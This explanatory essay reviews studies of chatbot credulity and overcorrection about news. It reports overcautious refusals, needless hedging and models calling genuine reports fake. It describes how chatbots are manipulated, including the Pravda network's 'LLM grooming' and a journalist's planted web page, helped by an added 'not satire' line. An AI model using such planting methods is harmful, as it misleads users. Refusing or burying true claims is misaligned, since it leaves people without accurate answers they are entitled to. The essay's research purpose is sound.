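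Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so Claude's score means three bad responses and Gemini's means five, which is too small a gap to rank them. The gap between Claude and Pi, which gave 17 bad responses, is more convincing. Scores can also change quickly. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, while Claude's rate stayed the same.

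Even Claude failed on some neutral questions. That August, NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had invented the remark. Six of the chatbots, including Claude, repeated it as fact. A politician insulting voters is not very surprising, so the claim wouldn't have conflicted much with what the models learned in training.

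### How the question is worded

The three kinds of prompt measure different things, and averaging their results hides this. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) gives separate results for each kind in a NewsGuard test of ten false claims about the war in Iran. The table shows how many of the claims the free version of Le Chat repeated.

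| Prompt | In English | In French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The overall English rate was 50%, but someone who simply asked whether a claim was true got a false answer one time in ten.

Responses to malign prompts are weak evidence of whether a chatbot treats its search results as true. Some of these prompts were requests for Le Chat to write a news story based on a false claim, and a chatbot could do that even if it had correctly classified the claim as false. This is a problem because propagandists can use the story, but a better policy on search results wouldn't fix it.

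Leaving out malign prompts can lower the measured rate considerably. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 20 false claims. The two chatbots repeated falsehoods in 27 of 120 responses (23%), and 19 of those 27 were responses to malign prompts. On the other 80 prompts, the rate was 10%.

Leading prompts are a fairer test because people's questions often contain assumptions. Suzgun and colleagues also found that chatbots readily accepted false details in a question. Le Chat's increase from one failure to six suggests that the user's wording influenced its answers. In one response, it confirmed a false claim about a typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle.

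Chatbots can also fail on neutral questions, especially about pictures. Over five months from February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims its reporters were checking, shortly before it published each article. It recorded 39 major errors. In one case, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real. Six of the 39 errors came after Full Fact had published its own correction.

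Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its count can't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of their consumer apps. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves, and a model may be unable to open a link. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The retest came after Full Fact published its corrections, so the chatbot had better pages to find.

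### The NPR test

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR ran a test with a more encouraging result, which NPR published in August as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

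A response counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, assessed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called a response muddled if it did only some of this. Meta AI, for instance, accepted that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Le Point had published no such story. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

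NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and a chatbot failed if nothing in its response challenged the claim. Both standards were lenient, since one good link or one late caveat was enough to pass.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's mostly failed to. A summary can omit the one accurate link among several false ones. But the engines wrote summaries for only some queries, and Bing for under half, so the summaries and links weren't tested on quite the same queries.

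The two results, three quarters debunked and a third false, are closer than they look, because a 35% rate of falsehoods with no non-answers means that 65% of responses were debunks. NPR also left out malign prompts and tested only the most popular chatbots, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The Decoder gives August 2025 falsehood rates for five of NPR's six chatbots, which average 29%, compared with 35% for all ten chatbots in the other test.

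Timing also helped the chatbots in NPR's test, because some of the narratives were seven months old and journalists had had time to refute them, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading. NPR also tested newer chatbots.

The best comparison is a NewsGuard audit from the same month, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), which tested eleven chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods and left malign prompts out of its main figure. In English, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time, almost the same as the quarter that the chatbots in NPR's test failed to debunk. The two tests aren't independent, because NewsGuard supplied NPR's narratives and fact-checks and also questioned the chatbots. But they suggest that most of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of prompts.

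Google told NPR that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a reasonable argument against treating any of these figures as the chance that an ordinary answer is false. It doesn't affect the comparison with search engines, which were tested on the same queries.

### The Pravda network

Much of the worry about planted falsehoods concerns a group of Russian websites called the Pravda network. Its sites copy almost all their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and in 2024 about 150 of them published more than 3.6 million articles, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. By April 2026, NewsGuard had counted 370 sites, 286 of them active.

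In February 2025, a research group called the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The group called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The following month, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a third of the time.

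On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues argued that the Pravda references were caused by data voids, topics with few reliable pages. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the references, the questions about obscure stories produced the other 20, and those about well-known falsehoods produced none. If the network had influenced chatbots in general, its sites should have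 appeared in answers about the well-known falsehoods too.

They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting responses that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that later tests often differ because chatbots start citing new debunks. This could explain part of the gap, since Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. It also means that NewsGuard tests chatbots at about the time they are most likely to repeat a false claim.

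The data void explanation fits the references to Pravda sites well, but it explains less about the 17 false answers that didn't use a Pravda link for support. The models could have found those claims on other websites, made them up, or learned them from propaganda in their training text, which would leave no link. The study therefore can't rule out grooming through training.

Even when a chatbot repeats a false claim because of a data void, the Pravda network's owners may have been trying to groom it, and the void might be why they succeeded. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states target data voids to manipulate chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues argue against this possibility because Pravda sites copy everything, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes millions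 of articles doesn't need to pick obscure topics, because some of its articles will be the only pages on a subject anyway.

The audit of pro-China claims also supports the data void explanation. Chatbots repeated 35% of the falsehoods about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez thought this was probably because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the results. The language of the question also mattered, and 33% of responses in Mandarin were false. When asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence in English but said yes in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency.

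Suzgun and colleagues found a similar weakness even where no propaganda was involved. The chatbots they tested correctly answered 79% of questions about Hindi news, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages, partly because they relied on English pages that gave different details. A chatbot that trusts its results equally in every language will therefore make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

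Disinformation sites make up a small share of the sources chatbots cite. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), four assistants cited about 28,700 sources. Around 130 citations on the war in Ukraine led to disinformation, and roughly three quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

Companies can block known propaganda sites, and Mistral told NewsGuard that it does. But after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Propagandists can also register new sites. Mistral's Le Chat repeated a false story that Germany's chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 as a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news site registered one day before the site published the story.

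A list of trusted outlets would not stop every falsehood. In June 2025, the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au spread a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard gives News.com.au a perfect score for reliability. To avoid repeating the claim, a chatbot needed to find the denial by Cargolux, the airline involved, which had tracking data for its own aircraft.

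### A planted page

A single writer can do on a small scale what the Pravda network does with millions of articles. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes a test from February 2026. He published a page on his own little-visited website that cited an invented contest, ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first.

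Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating Germain's ranking to anyone who asked, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude wasn't fooled, according to Futurism. The other chatbots sometimes said the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to work. Such a line is no evidence that a page is sincere, because a forger would include it too.

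Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so Germain's page filled a data void he had created. The subject also isn't on any list of topics that deserve extra doubt. A chatbot that followed Anthropic's two sentences on belief exactly would have accepted the page. Claude didn't, either because its other rules on sources protected it or because its search didn't return the page, and the test can't show which.

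One planted page on a silly subject shows how little effort such tricks can take, but not how often they succeed. Companies have an obvious motive to try them. Harpreet Chatha, a search optimization consultant, told the BBC that a firm could publish its own list of the best waterproof shoes, put its brand first, and probably get Google and ChatGPT to cite it. Anthropic's warning about product recommendations would apply in that case.

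### Questions about conspiracy theories

NewsGuard mostly tests chatbots on new false claims. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chatbots on five long-standing conspiracy theories and four that were new in November 2024. The researchers asked questions as a "casually curious" user would, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots were versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, including Grok's joking "Fun Mode".

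When asked about a conspiracy theory, most systems described it, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. Perplexity did this most consistently. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. In Fun Mode, Grok treated the question of whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election as a mystery, and it recommended websites that promote the theory that 9/11 was an inside job.

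The systems countered the theory more often when the question was leading (78% of responses) than when it was neutral (73%). Le Chat was an exception, countering it much more often when the question was neutral. The overall pattern is probably because models are trained on many rebuttals of famous theories, which makes it easy to recognise a question that assumes one is true. With a new claim, a model can draw only on what the user says and what it finds. Consistent with this, the systems did worse on the recent theories about Trump than on those about 9/11 or Barack Obama's birthplace.

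The assassination of President Kennedy was the exception among the old conspiracy theories. Every chatbot tended to stay non-committal and present several possible culprits. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that real questions about the killing remain unanswered, but they consider the non-committal answers a failure because belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more open to others. A chatbot can acknowledge those questions and still say that the evidence points to Lee Harvey Oswald.

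They also argue against lists of forbidden topics, since no company can keep one up to date. They would rather have chatbots recognise how conspiracy theorists ask questions. This would cover new theories, but it could also make a chatbot suspicious of an honest user. For example, when the US captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026, a user who asked why was asking a leading question about something that sounded like a hoax.

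*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, with OpenAI's usual safeguards, argued for or against a conspiracy theory. People's belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against it. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots promote conspiracy theories unprompted. But it suggests that a chatbot that argues for a false theory it found in a search could be about as persuasive as one that corrects it.

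### A seller's figures, and the missing true claims

NewsGuard has a financial interest in its results. It licenses its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to AI developers. It also now runs a rival chatbot, which it promotes in *About NewsGuard AI* as the only one that specialises in reliable answers about the news. It also claims there that, after more than a year of monthly reviews, the leading models spread falsehoods "on average 35% of the time". That is the figure for August 2025, and the other four months in the table above average 29%.

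The same interest affects how NewsGuard explains its findings. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the 20 false claims in the voice test, and NewsGuard credited Alexa+'s access to licensed news, which is much the same as what NewsGuard sells. Amazon has agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and others, but it also mentioned other safeguards. Nobody tested Alexa+ without the licensed news.

These concerns are a reason to rely more on the counts than on the explanations, and to prefer results broken down by prompt. But they don't make the counts wrong. NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules and many of the responses, and in its joint test with NPR, NPR's staff judged the responses themselves.

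A more serious weakness is that NewsGuard tests only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Perplexity repeated nearly half of NewsGuard's falsehoods in August 2025, and five months later it wrongly told Wired that Nicolás Maduro hadn't been captured. NewsGuard's audit could detect the repeated falsehoods but not the denial of a real event. Full Fact came across a similar denial by accident when Gemini 3.1 Pro insisted, even after the correction, that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

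Suzgun and colleagues tested true news, but they chose their questions for precise details rather than for how unlikely the events seemed. In a matching audit, researchers would pair each false claim with a true one that was equally surprising and new, and ask about both in the same words. Nobody appears to have done this with commercial chatbots.

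## Doubting too much, and the trade-off between the two errors

A chatbot can do well in an audit of false claims and still give bad answers about true ones. Overcorrection means rejecting or burying true claims, and it ranges from flat denial to an unnecessary "reportedly". Making a chatbot more sceptical usually makes overcorrection more common, so the right amount of doubt depends on how common false claims are and how much harm each error does.

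### How chatbots bury true claims

The bluntest form of overcorrection is denying a real event, as when ChatGPT told users that Nicolás Maduro hadn't been captured. Some chatbots go further and tell users that somebody has misled them, as Copilot did when it called genuine articles about James Comey's indictment fake. A less confident user might have stopped trusting the newspapers that published the articles.

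Needless hedging adds doubt to a claim that the evidence has settled, such as a death that several obituaries have reported. False balance gives a settled claim and its denial equal space. The sentence "some say Joe Biden won the 2020 election, while others dispute this" is literally true, but it would leave many readers thinking the result is in doubt.

Refusing to answer misleads people least, but they learn nothing. They also can't tell whether the chatbot found no evidence or a company rule kept it from answering.

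Hedging or refusing to answer is a mistake only when the evidence supports a firm answer. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of how models judge news claims, accounts for this by varying the evidence models are given. The December 2025 version has 4,222 claims, split about evenly among real, fake and ambiguous. When models see only evidence from before an event, the correct label for 3,533 of the claims is "ambiguous", so hedging on those is right. But leading models often chose "ambiguous" or refused to answer even when they had enough evidence to call a claim fake, which shows that too much hedging can leave false claims unchallenged as well as obscure true ones.

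### How readers respond to a mistaken fact-check

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured how such answers affect readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, so it would have scored 90% in an audit of only those. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

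Participants who had to view these fact-checks were 12.75 percentage points less likely than a control group to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false. They were also 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. Perhaps they expected a false headline to get a clear rejection, and took anything less as a sign that it might be true. The second result is weak evidence because it is based on only two headlines.

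Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by humans improved this by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines by 16 points. A chatbot that debunks false claims but never plainly confirms true ones may therefore miss much of the benefit of fact-checking.

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old and had no web search, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current chatbots. People's reactions to a wrong verdict have probably changed less. A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that reasoning and web search weren't enough to make models reliable at fact-checking.

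Chatbots can still help people judge the news. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes a four-week MIT study of 67 people, who were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot assisted them. However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill, so people who rely on a chatbot remain exposed to its mistakes.

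### Better discernment or a stricter bar

A chatbot may start accepting fewer false claims because it has become better at spotting them, or because it accepts fewer claims of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two changes. In this theory, a judge weighs the evidence for each claim and accepts the claim if the evidence is above a threshold.

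Let H be the share of true claims that a chatbot accepts, and F the share of false claims that it accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives these formulas:

discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bar: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the chatbot can't tell true claims from false ones at all. A c of zero means it rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones, and a higher c means it is stricter about which claims it accepts.

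A chatbot that gets better at telling true claims from false ones can reduce both credulity and overcorrection. If it only changes how much evidence it requires before believing a claim, it reduces one error and increases the other. For example, a chatbot that stops believing forged obituaries only because it now doubts all obituaries hasn't become better at telling which are real.

Suppose a lenient rule accepts 98% of true claims and 35% of false ones, while a strict rule accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Their d′ values are nearly equal, at 2.44 and 2.56, but their bars are far apart, at −0.83 and 0. The table shows how many mistakes each rule makes on 1,000 claims.

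| False claims in 1,000 | Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lenient | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| 100 | Strict | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 | Lenient | 10 | 175 | 185 |
| 500 | Strict | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The lenient rule makes fewer mistakes than the strict rule when less than about 24% of the claims are false, and more when the share is higher.

### When sorting the topics goes wrong

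These figures support Anthropic's decision to have Claude doubt claims on some topics more than on others. Suppose a chatbot reads 1,000 claims on ordinary topics, of which 100 are false, and 1,000 on unreliable topics, of which 500 are false. It would make 238 mistakes if it used the lenient rule for every claim and 200 if it used the strict rule. Using the lenient rule for ordinary topics and the strict one for unreliable topics would reduce the total to 153.

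This only works if the chatbot can sort the topics. If it got them exactly backwards, it would make 285 mistakes, more than with either rule alone. If it misplaced the same share of claims from each group, it would still make fewer mistakes than if it used the strict rule for everything, as long as that share stayed below about 36%.

Models sometimes distrust a category of accurate reporting. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had four models judge real articles from GossipCop, a research collection that includes celebrity stories and hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called genuine entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than genuine hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

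Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference, so the models weren't reacting only to the writing style. In a sample of the mistakes, Lai found that the models tended to treat claims about private life as impossible to verify and entertainment journalism as inferior reporting.

This matters for how much a chatbot trusts sources by default, because celebrity sites sometimes break important news. In 2009, TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A chatbot with this prejudice could doubt the kind of surprising report that Anthropic wants Claude to believe.

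The models had only the text of each article and couldn't search for confirmation, so they may do better in a chatbot that can search. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news roughly halved its wrongful rejections without detectably reducing how many fake stories it caught. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

So far, the calculation treats both errors as equally bad. When 100 of 1,000 claims are false, switching from the lenient rule to the strict one avoids accepting 25 false claims but rejects 72 more true ones. The strict rule is better only if accepting a false claim is more than about 2.9 times as bad as rejecting a true one. When only 10 of 1,000 claims are false, accepting a false claim has to be about 32 times as bad. As with the verification threshold, even a topic with reliable results may need the strict rule if false claims about it do enough harm.

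### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Research on people shows that trying to improve their discernment can easily make them more reluctant to believe any claim, without making them better at telling true from false. In the autumn of 2022, about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong viewed posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, advice on judging the news, or news coverage about misinformation, each in two versions. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones.

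In the United States, five of the six kinds of message reduced belief in the false claims, but four of the six also reduced belief in the true ones. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims nearly three times as much as any message lowered belief in true ones, and they were the only messages that improved discernment. In Poland, four of the six messages reduced belief in true claims, and only the fact-checks reduced belief in false ones. None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the researchers asked the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

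Another popular method is an online game called Bad News, in which players learn how manipulators work by spreading fake news themselves. Early studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the existing data using signal detection. In all but two cases, the game had made players more suspicious of news in general without making them better at telling true news from false.

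One of the two exceptions was an Indian study in which everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards. The second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first, neither discernment nor the bar changed significantly. A few other recent studies found better discernment, but the improvements were small.

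Even a good intellectual habit can make people doubt true claims along with false ones. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found that pupils who scored high on it gave lower ratings to both true and false news.

People may already be too sceptical of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news.

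But that result depends on the choice of headlines. Most of the studies used false stories that fact-checkers had picked out, which may be easier to recognise than ordinary errors. In three studies that took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, people were too credulous and worse at telling true from false.

### Warnings for models

Warnings can have the same side effect on language models. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same invented organisation. They gave five models simulated tools to carry out the actions the notices requested. A short warning about misinformation cut harmful actions by Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, but also cut legitimate actions from 89% to 48%.

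With the warning, the model set a higher bar for acting on a notice (its signal-detection criterion rose from −0.34 to 0.76) and was worse at telling genuine notices from false ones (d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43). Given 100 false and 100 genuine notices, it would have handled 59 wrongly with the warning and 40 without it. The warning would still be worthwhile if acting on a false notice were more than about 1.9 times as bad as ignoring a genuine one. That seems likely for payments but doubtful for a change of meeting room.

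The warning improved the models' stated judgments of which notices were credible, but the models still acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Gemini refused every false request for a payment or password, yet followed 48% of the false notices about schedules and other logistics, which it had given an average credibility of 1.7 out of 7. Similarly, a chatbot may use a web page in an answer even when it correctly rates the page as untrustworthy.

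Sometimes any kind of message can make a model more suspicious. In a separate test, text on an unrelated subject made Gemma-2-27B rate genuine public guidance 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale, and AI-written stories 0.19 points lower. This test shows little about how the model treats falsehoods, because Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 of the AI-written stories and found none verifiably false.

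Asking a model to rate a message before acting on it worked better than the warning given to Gemini. On 204 real scams and false claims, this step cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful actions from 92% to 78% and Gemma-2-9B's from 94% to 87%. Both models carried out 97.5% of genuine requests with or without it. The gains are modest and both models are small, but the improvement came from better telling deceptive messages from genuine ones.

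Training the two models on examples of both false and genuine notices had a much larger effect. Llama's rate of harmful actions fell to 27%, compared with 97% for a version trained only on genuine notices, and its legitimate actions fell by only three points. Gemma's harmful actions fell from 99% to 16%, but its legitimate actions fell by 15 points. When the researchers didn't ask for a rating first, the protection was weaker, and Llama still acted on 71% of the false messages.

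A better-worded warning can also avoid the side effect. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 214,646 fact-checked claims to map the persuasion methods that false claims rely on, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority. They told GPT-4o-mini about these methods and reminded it that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false.

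The model then rated 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its training. The briefing raised its average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale and lowered its average rating of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63. A general reminder to think about accuracy had no effect.

The sentence about persuasive language mattered even more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the briefing lowered Gemini's ratings of true claims but not of false ones, halving the gap between them from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the sentence added, the gap widened to 1.96. Briefing a chatbot on how propagandists write may therefore make it distrust honest journalism that is vividly written, unless it is also instructed not to.

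People benefited less. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing did not significantly improve average discernment, though it helped with claims they found unfamiliar and left their belief in true claims unchanged. Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models may have partly learned to recognise AI-written text.

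*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where even a plain warning did not significantly reduce accuracy. Groups of three copies of a model discussed a question and voted on the answer. When all three had read a false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. When they had read a true passage or none, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

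These results probably differ from Gemini's because Becker and colleagues asked about common sense, morality and general knowledge, where a model that disregarded the passage could fall back on what it had learned in training. Gemini could not have learned in training whether an invented organisation had moved a meeting. Training can't supply news from after a model's cutoff either, so a general warning to distrust search results will probably do more harm there than on settled facts.

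### Where falsehoods are rare

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argued that when misinformation is rare, raising trust in reliable news does more good than fighting falsehoods. Studies in the United States and Europe typically find that unreliable sources supply about 5% or less of the news people read. In experiments, people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of false news. The researchers scored a population by the reliable news it accepts minus the misinformation it accepts:

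score = (95% × 0.60) − (5% × 0.30) = 57% − 1.5% = 55.5%

If nobody believed any misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points. Persuading people to accept about 61.6% of reliable news, instead of 60%, would raise it just as much. In the researchers' simulations, a rise to 61% was enough.

The argument is weaker for chatbots. People reject 40% of true news, but the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested with web search got at most 11% of questions about true news wrong, so they have far less room to improve. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, the lenient rule in the earlier example would reject 19 true claims and accept about 18 false ones, so eliminating either error would do about as much good.

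The score also counts every item equally, and Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the possibility that a few falsehoods are extraordinarily harmful. They reply that a true report could counter each falsehood, and believing it would do as much good as the falsehood does harm. They add that much misinformation seems to have little effect on people. The first reply holds only if the true report exists and people see it, which is often not the case in a data void.

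The 5% figure comes from classifying whole news sources, so a reliable newspaper's mistakes count as reliable news. It leaves out personal posts, group chats and memes, and the researchers warn that misinformation may be more common in poorer countries.

Most importantly for a chatbot, the results of a particular search can contain a larger share of misinformation than people's reading does on average. For example, someone who asks about a rumour gets pages about that rumour. The argument therefore supports trusting results on ordinary news, but not on topics where manipulation is common.

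The share of misinformation could also rise if chatbots became more trusting. Acerbi and colleagues accept that misinformation is rare partly because people have worked to fight it. In their simulations, it became common only if believing a falsehood increased the supply of falsehoods about a hundred times as much as believing true news increased the supply of true news. They consider this highly unrealistic. But they modelled ordinary readers, and a forger has more to gain from deceiving a popular chatbot.

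Nieman Lab (2022) wrote that it is probably easier to debunk a false story than to increase trust in reliable news. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to change public opinion, but much less so for a developer, who can make a chatbot more trusting by changing its instructions.

### Tests that count both errors

A developer who changes those instructions needs to measure both errors, but most tests of search assistants measure only credulity. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), for example, places one plausible false article at the top of artificial search results. Six leading models became much less accurate, although they could have searched further and found the truth. The result is good evidence that these models are credulous, but a model that always ignored the top result would pass the test and do badly on ordinary searches, where the top result is usually right.

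Other tests supply some of the missing features. Kanaan and colleagues gave every false notice a genuine counterpart. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) rewards models for accepting valid corrections and resisting invalid ones, though the corrections come from users, not web pages. *LiveFact* changes the correct answer as evidence arrives, so it can separate justified uncertainty from needless hedging. Researchers could combine these features by auditing matched true and false claims and repeating the questions as new pages appear.

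Such an audit would have to report the two errors separately. Pfänder and Altay give the example of one group that accepts 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another that accepts 80% of true news and 50% of false news. The gap between true and false news is 30 points in both groups, but the first is too sceptical and the second too credulous. The audit should also report results separately for each kind of topic, as Lai recommends, because a good average can hide a prejudice against one kind of reporting.

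The researchers would also have to decide how to score a refusal. *LLMLagBench* notes that a model can score lower on events after its cutoff just because it refuses to answer more often. Developers have a reason to make their chatbots guess if a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer, and to make them refuse if it scores as well as a correct one.
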